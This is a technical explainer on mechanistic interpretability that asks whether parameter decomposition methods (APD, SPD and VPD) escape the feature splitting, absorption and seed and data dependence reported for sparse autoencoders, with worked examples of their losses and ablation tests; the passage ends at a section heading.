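# Whether parameter decomposition inherits the failures of sparse autoencoders

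## Sparse autoencoders, their reported failures and the case for decomposing weights

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition are two ways of breaking a trained neural network into parts small enough for a person to study. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network turns an input into an output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides the network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, while parameter decomposition divides its weights, the numbers learned in training, which stay the same for every input. Researchers have reported several failures in SAEs, and the developers of parameter decomposition present their methods partly as a remedy. So far they have tried these methods mainly on toy models and small language models.

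### Activations, weights and superposition

A network processes its input in layers. A typical layer multiplies a vector x (a list of numbers) by a weight matrix W, then passes the result through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a language model, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the vector at each position separately.

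A neural network produces different activations for a picture of a cat and a picture of the Eiffel Tower, but its weights are the same for both. Lee Sharkey, an early SAE researcher who now works on parameter decomposition at the interpretability company Goodfire, uses this example in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He argues that the network may need quite different parts of its weights for the two pictures, and that those parts are worth finding.

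Neurons, the single coordinates of an activation vector, are often poor units to study because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied an explanation called superposition, in which the network represents more features, meaning properties of the input, than its activation vector has dimensions. Each feature has a direction, and the directions overlap a little.

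Elhage and colleagues' toy model compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstructs it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). When there are five features that are always active and h has two dimensions, the model keeps the two most important features and drops the other three. When the features are rarely active, it stores more than two, but they interfere with one another. If five features are stored in directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, a feature of strength 1 registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative bias b can remove the small positive ones. This filtering works only while few features are active at once, which is why superposition depends on sparsity. They add that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

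### The sparse autoencoder and the transcoder

If a network does store its features in superposition, someone who wants to read them has to find more directions than there are dimensions. An SAE attempts this with a large learned dictionary. It turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers f₁(x), f₂(x), … fₙ(x), most of them zero, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of dictionary directions:

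x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

One unit of the dictionary, with its direction dᵢ, is a latent. Training adjusts the latents over a large sample of activations to make the following loss small, here in the form given in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025):

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · sparsity(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term, weighted by λ, grows with the number or total strength of the active latents. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k strongest latents. After training, a person or a language model labels a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active.

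Only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the network's behaviour, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out. The sparsity term reflects a guess about what a good explanation looks like. It penalises the latents that are active on a given input, regardless of how many the dictionary contains. Suppose that one latent covers all punctuation marks, and that the activations for commas and question marks differ slightly. A single direction has to compromise between them. Giving each mark its own latent reduces the reconstruction error, and there is still only one active latent per mark, so the sparsity term does not penalise the larger dictionary.

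A transcoder uses a large dictionary with few active latents, as an SAE does, but it approximates an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing a vector from itself. A cross-layer transcoder also writes to later layers. Transcoders therefore describe the step between two sets of activations, but they do so by substituting a different computation for the layer's own. On The Cognitive Revolution, Sharkey gives the extreme example of a layer that passes its input through unchanged. If a million features pass through that layer, the transcoder needs a million latents, even though the layer does nothing to them.

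### The four failures

In splitting, several narrower latents replace one general latent as the dictionary grows. For example, a small dictionary may have a latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent covers them instead. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a latent for female names becomes a latent for female names other than Lily once another latent covers "Lily".

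Seed dependence means that two training runs end with different latents when they differ only in the seed, the number that determines their random starting values. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how likely it is that a latent similar to a given one will reappear in another run. Latents from different runs may differ and still work equally well.

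Data dependence means that an SAE's latents change with the amount or subject matter of its training text. For example, an SAE trained on cookery pages might separate simmering from frying but group all legal terms together, even though the network itself distinguishes those terms. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) focuses on the amount of text, while *C²R* (2026) includes checks on both amount and subject matter.

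Some of these may not be failures. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told Sharkey that he had thought of splitting as a benefit because it gives finer resolution, like telling French vanilla from ordinary vanilla. Sharkey replied that a large dictionary might have one latent for each position a cat can be in. If the rest of the network treats them all as cats, the extra latents make the explanation longer but no more accurate. He allowed that some dictionary size might match the variables the network uses, but he saw no guarantee of it, and one group of latents might need further splitting while another had already split too far. Who is right depends on whether the network uses the finer distinction. The standard SAE loss cannot determine that, because it contains no term for what later layers do with x.

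### The developers' case for weights

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of parts, of which the network needs only a few on any one input. Each part is called a parameter component and may span several weight matrices. Most of the argument concerns three methods: attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, January 2025), stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, June 2025) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, 2026). They differ mainly in how they determine which parts the network needs on a given input.

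*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), the APD paper, gives the fullest statement of the motivation for decomposing weights. Training stores whatever a network learns in its weights, so the paper treats the weights as the natural place to look for the network's mechanisms, meaning the steps of its algorithm. Goodfire's post *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares studying activations to reading a program's runtime variables without opening its source code. An unnamed Goodfire researcher quoted in the post says that dictionary methods give "a lot about the structure of the dataset, and not so much the computations".

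For example, some networks arrange the seven days of the week around a circle, so that a single rotation turns any day into the next. The weights may contain only this one rotation, but Sharkey expects that an SAE might find one latent for the day after Tuesday, another for the day after Wednesday, and so on, because each is a distinct pattern in the data.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that parameter decomposition "suggests solutions" to feature splitting and to the problem of defining what a feature is, both of which bear on the reported failures of sparse autoencoders.

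Defining a feature is an old problem in the field. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that people can interpret excludes concepts that people do not yet have. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Braun and colleagues object that this explains one network by reference to another, and propose instead that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Under their definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism for exactly that combination.

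The proposal is attractive, but it moves the difficulty to the word "mechanism", and it is only as definite as the decomposition behind it. Addition alone does not fix one. For any full set of perpendicular unit vectors uᵢ,

W = (Wu₁)u₁ᵀ + (Wu₂)u₂ᵀ + … + (Wu_d)u_dᵀ

holds exactly, and every rotation of the set gives different parts with the same sum. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, make the general point that a weight matrix usually admits many decompositions and that the weights alone do not pick out the ones the network uses. The choice has to come from the demand that few parts be necessary on each input, and so partly from the inputs. Sharkey himself is cautious here. He told The Cognitive Revolution that no decomposition, of activations or of weights, is simply the right one, because each cuts a continuous object into discrete pieces.

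Braun and colleagues offer a thought experiment about splitting, in which a layer applies a linear map W to a d-dimensional space of activations. A transcoder can keep improving its loss by adding narrower latents to describe the map. But parameter components have to add up to W, so they argue that the best solution is one d-dimensional component, and that with extra components the total would no longer equal W.

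A numerical example makes it easier to judge the claim that parts which must add up to W will not split. With d = 2 and a hundred unit vectors xᵢ spaced evenly around the circle, a transcoder-like solution would give each direction its own part, (Wxᵢ)xᵢᵀ, and use one part at a time, which reproduces the output Wxᵢ perfectly. The hundred parts add up to 50W instead of W. Dividing each part by 50 corrects the sum, but the active part then produces only a fiftieth of the output, so the network needs the others as well and can no longer use one part at a time.

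However, one further component equal to −49W would also correct the sum, provided that the method never has to activate it. Sharkey described a similar weakness in APD, where a component that is never active can make up for errors in the active ones. SPD and VPD address this with a stricter requirement, the ablation test, under which the output must stay the same when the components that an input does not need are partly or wholly removed in any combination. Much of the case against splitting therefore depends on how well a trained decomposition passes this test.

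The developers have grown more confident over time. The SPD paper presented parameter decomposition as a suggested solution to feature splitting. The later VPD paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), says that parameter decomposition methods "should not exhibit feature splitting", and one of its headings states flatly that VPD does not suffer from it. These claims cover absorption only if one accepts Sharkey's description of it as a particularly bad case of splitting. Seed dependence and data dependence need separate arguments.

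Most of the evidence comes from the people who built the methods. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and Sharkey co-wrote all three main papers, first at Apollo Research and then at Goodfire. Christensen and Smith applied SPD as independent researchers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), but they also contributed to SPD's development and thank its developers for frequent debate. Cao and colleagues, at the University of Florida, are further removed from the developers, but they tested VPD as a baseline for their own method, which gives them an interest in VPD performing worse.

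### What it would mean to inherit a failure

Parameter decomposition would most directly inherit the failures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by sharing their cause. In the podcast episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan), the host suggested that APD is almost a sparse autoencoder for the network itself. Sharkey agreed that there are many parallels but warned against overstating them. He said the main one is the aim of describing a network with as few objects as possible. If that aim causes splitting and absorption in SAEs, it should encourage the same failures when decomposing weights, unless another part of the loss counteracts it.

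A footnote in the SPD paper shows that similar-looking penalties can create opposite incentives. Suppose the penalty squares whatever it measures. An SAE latent with activation 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two copies at half strength add 0.25 each, or 0.5 together, so duplication lowers the penalty. SPD applies its penalty to a score between 0 and 1 for how necessary a part is on the given input. Cutting a necessary part in two raises the penalty from about 1 to about 2, because the network needs both halves and each scores about 1. This rules out duplicates that are active together, but not narrow parts that are active on different inputs, which is what splitting usually means.

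A parameter decomposition could show the same symptom for another reason. VPD adds a penalty on components that many inputs need, and that penalty could break up a general component even if the ablation test had removed the incentive for splitting found in SAEs. Two seeds could also give different components because a matrix has many decompositions. Counting or comparing components detects the symptom, but to identify the cause an experimenter has to change the suspected penalty or setting and see whether the symptom changes too.

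Finally, parameter decomposition may replace splitting with a different failure, in which one component does two unrelated jobs. SPD and VPD build their components from rank-one matrices of the form uvᵀ, which read along one direction v and write along one direction u. Two such matrices that read along different directions v₁ and v₂ but write along the same direction u add up to u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which is also rank-one. A method could therefore pass every test for splitting and still return such a component.

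## How the three parameter decomposition methods work

All three methods leave the trained network unchanged and train a separate set of parts to account for its weights. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* explains the aim with an example. A language model might store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and removing that fact from the weights should not change the model's predictions on a prompt that does not involve it.

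Braun and colleagues require that the parts add up to the weights (faithfulness), that the network need few of them on each input (minimality), and that each part involve as little computational machinery as possible (simplicity). In practice, simplicity means low rank. A rank-one matrix can write along only one direction, while a rank-two matrix can write combinations of two. SPD and VPD keep these requirements but change how the method determines whether the network needs a part.

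### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

In APD, each parameter component has one entry for every weight in the network. Let θ be the network's weights written as one long list, and let P₁, P₂, … P_C be the components. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C. Because each component is as large as the network, a hundred components take up a hundred times as much memory.

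A training step begins with an ordinary run of the original network on a batch of inputs. APD then has to estimate how much each component matters to each output. Testing every combination of removals would take far too many runs, so APD uses gradients instead. The attribution of component c on input x is

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) · Σₒ ( Σᵢ (∂fₒ/∂θᵢ) · P_c,ᵢ )² ]

where d is the number of outputs and ∂fₒ/∂θᵢ is the rate at which output o changes with weight i. The inner sum estimates how far output o would move if component c disappeared. Squaring the result makes a push upwards count as much as a push downwards.

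This estimate is exact if the output depends linearly on the weights, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Braun and colleagues give the example of attention heads with a saturated softmax. The softmax turns a head's scores into the proportions in which it attends to earlier tokens (words or pieces of words). When nearly all of the attention goes to one token, a small change in the scores barely changes these proportions, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing a whole component might redirect the head. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues note that such errors feed back into training, because a wrong attribution selects the wrong component, which the method then trains to do the job.

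Next, APD keeps the components with the largest attributions and drops the rest. Inputs need different numbers of components, so the experiments limit the total across a whole batch. In two toy experiments, Braun and colleagues used batches of 256 inputs and set k, the average number of components per input, to 1.28. APD then kept about 328 component-and-input pairs per batch, and one input could receive three components while another received none.

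The network then runs a second time, with its weights replaced by the sum of the selected components. The minimality loss measures the difference between this output and the original one. It trains only the selected components, making them better at producing the network's output on that input. Because two networks can compute the same output in different ways, Braun and colleagues sometimes also train the components so that the second run matches some of the original hidden activations.

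The last term favours low rank. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. APD adds up the singular values of the selected components, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1, a quantity based on the spectral (or Schatten) p-norm. Take p = 0.5 and compare a matrix with a single singular value of 1 with a matrix that has two singular values of 0.71. Their squared entries add up to the same total, but the first matrix incurs a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of about 1.68. The whole loss is

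L = L_faithfulness + β · L_minimality + α · L_simplicity

with β and α as adjustable weights.

These terms come from an argument about description length. Suppose naming one of C components takes log₂C bits, and describing a component takes α bits per unit of rank. With 1,024 components, naming one takes 10 bits. Two rank-one pieces that the network uses together take 20 + 2α bits as separate components, but only 10 + 2α as one component of rank two. When the network uses only one of the pieces, the merged component takes α bits more than that piece alone. Merging therefore shortens the average description if the network uses the two pieces together often enough, and α sets how often that is. At α = 0, everything merges and the decomposition returns the original network. As α grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one.

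APD's level of detail therefore depends on how we choose to measure description length, as well as on the network. In practice, it also depends on the average number of components per input, which the person running APD sets in advance. This matters for splitting because a parameter decomposition, like a sparse autoencoder, can be finer or coarser.

### The ablation test

APD's second run removes all the unselected components at once. That is a weaker demand than it seems, because components can cancel.

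Suppose a network's single output is 5 on some input, and three components R, A and B contribute 5, 3 and −3 to it. If the contributions add, the attributions are 5, 3 and 3. With k = 1, APD keeps R and removes A and B together. The output is still 5, so the minimality loss is zero and A and B appear irrelevant. But removing only A would change the output to 2, and removing only B would change it to 8.

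Ignoring two components that have no joint effect causes problems when someone tries to combine explanations. Suppose a second input needs R and A but not B. An explanation that covers both inputs would keep R and A, which together give 8 on the first input instead of 5. The explanation of the first input was correct only while A and B were both removed.

The ablation test rules this out. Give each component a mask, a number that multiplies it, so that 1 leaves the component whole and 0 removes it. On a given input, the masks of the important components stay at 1. The output must then remain approximately the same for every choice of the other masks between 0 and 1. If A and B are the unimportant components, their possible masks form a square:

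| Mask of A | Mask of B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

The faithfulness loss covers the first row, where every component is present, and APD's second run covers the second row. The test covers the whole square, including its interior. A and B fail the test, so both must count as important on this input unless training changes the components.

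The same problem occurs on a larger scale with the hundred narrow parts around a circle, the earlier example of how splitting might enter a parameter decomposition. On the input x₁, the part made for that direction gives the correct output Wx₁. The other 99 parts together give 49Wx₁, and the leftover component −49W gives −49Wx₁. Removing the 99 parts and the leftover component together leaves the correct output, but removing only the leftover component gives 50 times the correct output.

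In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues imagine an extreme case with a separate component for every training example, built to reproduce the network's output on that example, plus one component that makes the sum match the network's weights and never counts as important. This decomposition would reconstruct every training output perfectly, but it would only be a lookup table, which anyone could build without examining how the network works. It fails the ablation test because the components for other examples interfere when they are present.

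Braun and colleagues had already described this kind of failure in the APD paper. They also stated the strict requirement, but judged a direct check intractable and used attributions to estimate whether it held. Attributions let APD catch some of these failures. In the circle example, the leftover component's attribution is 49 times as large as the correct part's, so APD would select it and the second run would give the wrong output. But APD can still miss cancelling components that are smaller than the ones it keeps, as A and B are, and components whose effect the gradient underestimates. Its simplicity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty applies only to selected components, so a component that APD never selects can have any rank without adding to the loss.

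Training results also support the stricter test. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training directly on a version with all the unimportant subcomponents removed easily achieves almost perfect reconstruction. They do not use this as a training objective, because a decomposition can score well on it without capturing more of the network's computation.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

SPD makes the ablation test part of the training loss. According to the SPD paper's acknowledgements, Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, suggested training on an early version of the random-ablation loss, which the group had until then treated only as a way to validate APD's results.

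SPD also changes the unit. It writes each weight matrix W as an approximate sum of rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent belongs to one matrix and consists of two vectors. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.36 million. The number of subcomponents may exceed the rank of the matrix, which allows SPD to represent mechanisms in superposition. In APD's terms, SPD starts at the fine-grained extreme, where every component has rank one. Clustering must then combine the subcomponents of any mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several matrices.

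On each training step, SPD runs the original network and records the activation vector a that enters each matrix. For every subcomponent, it then computes v_cᵀa, which measures how strongly a aligns with v_c, the direction the subcomponent reads. A separate small neural network for each subcomponent turns this number into a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1, which predicts how much of the subcomponent must be kept on that input.

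SPD then draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and sets the mask to

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) · r_c

so that the mask is equally likely to fall anywhere between g_c and 1. If g_c is 1, the mask is always 1. If g_c is 0, the mask can be anything from complete removal to no removal. With g_c = 0.6 and r_c = 0.5, the mask is 0.8, which removes a fifth of the subcomponent.

Multiplying every subcomponent by its mask gives a new weight matrix,

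W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ

SPD runs the network with these masked matrices, and the stochastic reconstruction loss measures how much the output differs from the original network's. One random draw of masks per training step is enough in practice, because training gradually covers many combinations. An additional loss masks one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal than randomly masking all layers at once.

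Reconstruction alone has a useless solution. If the importance networks output 1 for everything, no mask ever removes anything. SPD therefore adds the minimality penalty, which sums |g_c|ᵖ over all subcomponents, for some positive power p. The full loss is

L = L_faithfulness + β₁ · L_stochastic + β₂ · L_layerwise + β₃ · L_minimality

Raising the importance g_c raises the mask, so the reconstruction loss pushes g_c up when a small mask damages the output, while the minimality penalty pushes it down. The importance should therefore stay high only where removing the subcomponent damages the output.

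For the cancelling pair, suppose that R has importance 1 and that A and B both have importance 0. The output is then 5 + 3(m_A − m_B), where both masks are random. The average squared error is 1.5, whereas APD's second run had no error. Giving A and B importances of 1 eliminates the error but adds 2 to the minimality penalty. This lowers the total loss if β₃ is below 0.75. Training can also change u and v so that the cancellation disappears. The random masks therefore discourage cancelling components, but how strongly depends on the weights of the loss terms.

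SPD has no simplicity loss, since its subcomponents have rank one by construction. This removes a conflict in APD, where the simplicity loss lowered singular values while the faithfulness loss required the components to sum to the full weights. The conflict caused shrinkage in APD, meaning that components pointed in the right direction but were too small, and other components had to supply the difference. SPD penalises a subcomponent's importance without penalising its size. If the importance settles at 0.95 instead of 1, the mask can remove at most five percent of the subcomponent.

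SPD also trains more of its parts at once. In APD, components outside the top k get no gradient from the output comparison, and the selection changes abruptly when a component crosses the threshold. In SPD, even a subcomponent with importance 0 usually has a mask above zero, so it receives a gradient and training can correct a mistaken importance.

The importance networks play a role similar to that of a sparse autoencoder's encoder, which decides which latents are active. Researchers usually keep that encoder simple, because if only a very complicated function can detect a feature in the activations, it is doubtful whether the network itself represents it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue in the SPD paper that this concern applies less to parameter decomposition, and that SPD should in principle work with any method of predicting importances. The argument is reasonable as long as the ablation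 test is effective, because a wrong prediction then shows up as a change in the network's output. If the test is weak, a powerful importance network has more room to select convenient combinations of components.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Random masks are a poor test of the worst case when there are many subcomponents. If 200 subcomponents all have importance 0, and half contribute +1 to the output and half contribute −1, their contributions cancel when all are present. Random masks typically move the output by about 4, because most of the errors still cancel. Keeping every positive contribution and removing every negative one moves it by 100, but a random draw will practically never produce that combination.

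VPD therefore adds a second set of masks, chosen to make the reconstruction worse. The formula is still m = g + (1 − g)r, but an optimiser now chooses r by gradient ascent on the reconstruction loss, keeping every value between 0 and 1. For A and B, it pushes one mask to 1 and the other to 0. The error is then 3 and the squared error 9, six times the average under random masks. The optimiser cannot change the mask of a subcomponent with importance 1, so VPD can reduce this error only by raising the importances or changing the subcomponents.

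An unrestricted search would be too strict. When a network performs many computations in superposition, the inactive ones still add a little noise. Suppose a hundred inactive circuits each contribute +0.01 and another hundred each contribute −0.01. The noise cancels in the normal network, but an adversary could keep only the positive contributions and shift the output by 1. Most people would still say the network was not using these circuits. Counting them as important would make the description much longer to cover a coincidence that hardly ever matters.

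Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find flaws that affect many inputs, such as when removing biology knowledge also damages unrelated text, so they limit how closely r can adapt to a single input. In evaluation, they restart the search on each batch and give each subcomponent one value of r for the entire batch. In training, each position in the batch keeps its own values of r from one step to the next while the text at that position changes. The optimiser updates these values three times per training step, which takes much less compute than a new search. The persistent values may get stuck and stop finding real weaknesses, so the evaluation uses fresh values and more steps.

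VPD also keeps the random masks in the loss, mainly to stop training from stalling at the start, but also to prevent it from sacrificing average performance to improve the worst case. For both kinds of mask, VPD applies the ablations to a random selection of weight matrices on each step, from one matrix to all of them. This replaces SPD's separate layerwise loss and covers a wider variety of ablations without extra runs of the network.

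VPD handles faithfulness differently too. It defines a delta component for each matrix as the remainder after subtracting all the subcomponents:

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ)

The subcomponents and the delta component therefore add up to W exactly at every point in training. That alone would show nothing about the subcomponents, since the delta component could contain the whole matrix. But VPD fixes the delta component's importance at 0 on every input, and the random and adversarial masks act on it as they do on any unimportant subcomponent. If it contained something the network needed, partly removing it would change the output. This masking directly tests for the kind of leftover component that the circle example depended on.

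The reconstruction losses never reach zero, and a delta component can have a higher rank than a subcomponent, so it could still contain some hidden computation. VPD therefore also penalises the average square of the delta component's entries. By the end of the main language-model run, that average was about 0.0000024, so a typical entry had a magnitude of about 0.0015.

The complete loss has five terms. Their coefficients in the language-model run were:

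| Loss term | Coefficient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | Keep the output stable under the most harmful masks that gradient ascent finds |
| Stochastic reconstruction | 0.5 | Keep the output stable under random masks |
| Minimality penalty | 0.0002 | Reduce the number of subcomponents needed per input |
| Frequency penalty | 0.0001 | Discourage one subcomponent from doing several unrelated jobs |
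| Delta penalty | 10,000,000 | Keep the remainder small |

The coefficients are not directly comparable because the terms have very different scales. The delta penalty is an average over millions of tiny squared numbers, while the minimality penalty is a sum of thousands of importances. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that their choice of losses is optimal. The form of the frequency penalty, in particular, came largely from trial and error.

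The exponent p in the minimality penalty falls from 2 at the start of training to 0.4 at the end. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always adds 1 to the penalty. One with an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 when p is 2, but about 0.4 when p is 0.4. Small importances are therefore barely penalised early in training, which makes the optimisation easier. Later, they are penalised relatively heavily, which pushes them towards zero. As p falls, the penalty more closely approximates a count of the subcomponents in use.

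VPD also replaces SPD's small importance networks with one large transformer, which takes as input the activations entering every decomposed matrix at every position in the text. It can therefore use information from later layers to estimate whether an earlier subcomponent matters. SPD's separate networks could not do this, and its developers had suspected that this limitation might make some subcomponents seem necessary.

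The test is still stricter in one way than the definition of a parameter component requires. Suppose A and B belong to one rank-two mechanism that has no effect on the current input. Removing the whole mechanism is harmless, but VPD masks the two subcomponents separately and would have to count both as important. Only clustering after training would show that they belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this causes substantial problems in practice. If it does, VPD would overstate the number of subcomponents an input needs, which is a different error from the one the ablation test prevents.

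### The decomposed language model

Much of the language-model evidence comes from one run of VPD on a small transformer with four layers and about 67 million parameters. About 28 million of these are outside the embeddings (the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back). Bushnaq and colleagues trained this model on a subset of the Pile, a large public text dataset. The model takes up to 512 tokens at a time and represents each position with a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer has six attention heads and an MLP with 3,072 neurons.

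They decomposed six matrices in each layer, 24 in all: the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention layer, and the two matrices that lead into and out of the MLP neurons. They did not decompose the embedding matrices.

Before training, they had to decide how many subcomponents each matrix could have:

| Matrix | Dimensions | Subcomponents per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 768 × 768 | 512 |
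| Key | 768 × 768 | 512 |
| Value | 768 × 768 | 1,024 |
| Output | 768 × 768 | 1,024 |
| Into the MLP neurons | 768 × 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Out of the MLP neurons | 3,072 × 768 | 3,584 |

This gives 9,728 subcomponents per layer and 38,912 in total. None of these matrices can have a rank above 768, so the two MLP matrices have at least four times as many subcomponents as their maximum rank. The query and key matrices have only 512 each. If one of them has full rank, 512 rank-one subcomponents cannot reproduce it exactly, and the delta component has to contain the remainder. For these matrices, the decomposition relies on the assumption that the remainder has little effect on the output.

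Training began with a 400-step warm-up that only brought the subcomponents closer to adding up to the original matrices. The main run took 400,000 steps, each on 64 passages of 512 tokens, for a total of about 13 billion token positions, compared with about 52 billion for the original model's training. The reconstruction losses compared the predicted probabilities for the next token with the original model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

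The importance network had eight layers, took in 27,648 numbers per position and produced 38,912 importances. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the target model has. These weights are used to find the decomposition and are not part of the resulting description of the target model. However, searching for a short description takes a lot of compute even at this scale, and the network that determines which parts of the target model matter is more complex than the target model itself.

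At the end of training, most of the available subcomponents were unused. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as alive if its average importance is above one in a million, and 9,972 passed this threshold. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at any given token, or about 2.1 percent of those alive. The numbers vary considerably by layer:

| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Needed per token |
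|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The run thus had almost four times as many subcomponents available as it used. The developers suggest staying within about a factor of two of the number needed, though they say the method is not extremely sensitive to this setting. Spare capacity is useful for studying splitting, since a method with an incentive to split would have had room to do so. But a single run cannot show whether splitting occurred, because that requires comparing decompositions of different sizes.

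The figure of 205 is based on causal importance, which is only one way to define whether a subcomponent is active. The VPD paper also uses subcomponent activation, ‖u_c‖ · v_cᵀa, where a is the activation vector entering the matrix. This measures how strongly the subcomponent responds locally, regardless of what later layers do with the result. A subcomponent can have a large activation and an importance of 0 if later computations suppress its effect. With superposition, many subcomponents overlap slightly with the current input, so far more of them respond than the output depends on. The activity of an SAE latent is also purely local.

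## Whether components split when more are allowed

Researchers can detect splitting by training the same method at two or more sizes and comparing the units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this with SAEs on a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which gave the first account of the problem. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII characters.

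This result has two possible explanations. The network may store many fine-grained features close together, which a small dictionary merges into one. Bricken and colleagues leaned towards this explanation and conjectured that a large enough dictionary might find the "true features". Alternatively, the network may use a few broad features, and the narrow latents may be combinations of them that the SAE learns because they lower its training loss. In that case, a larger dictionary may describe the network less accurately.

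### Why a larger dictionary favours narrower latents

Separate latents for commas and question marks lower the reconstruction error, and the SAE loss doesn't penalise the extra dictionary entry. Narrow latents can lower the loss even when they don't improve the reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one per colour and one per shape, needs two active latents to rebuild a blue square. A dictionary of nine latents, one for every combination, needs only one. Both can rebuild the activations exactly, but the nine-latent dictionary has a lower loss because its sparsity term is smaller.

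Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1. If the penalty is the sum of the active latents' strengths, using both latents gives a penalty of 2. A single "blue square" latent pointing halfway between them needs a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. If the penalty is instead the number of active latents, it falls from 2 to 1. Going from six latents to nine is a small increase, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three properties with ten possible values each need 30 latents if the dictionary keeps them separate and 1,000 if it combines them. The loss does not limit this growth, so it can continue until the dictionary is full.

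Leask and colleagues looked for this in eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and in two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that information and now represents it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified most latents by the cosine similarity between their directions and the closest direction in the smaller dictionary.

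Much of the growth was new information. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. A method that uses more units when it has more capacity may therefore be finding things it had missed, and counting units cannot distinguish this from splitting.

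The remaining latents overlapped with the smaller dictionary. Some were narrower versions of a single latent, as in the base64 example, but others resembled several latents, as a "blue square" latent would. Leask and colleagues examined these combinations by training a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents to rebuild 49,152 directions, and it used about four for each. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

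This is good evidence that many narrow latents contain recognisable broader ones, but weaker evidence that they contain nothing else, because the meta-SAE accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and indivisible. They are unsure whether such a set exists and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. Sharkey and Bart Bussmann worked on both this criticism of SAEs and the VPD paper, which proposes a remedy.

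The GPT-2 dictionaries also had no obvious size at which to stop adding latents. As they grew from 12,288 to 98,304 latents, the average number active on a token stayed between 42 and 44, while each doubling reduced the reconstruction error, which fell from 1.46 to 1.14 overall. If parameter decomposition avoids splitting, adding components should eventually stop improving the result.

### The argument from the ablation test

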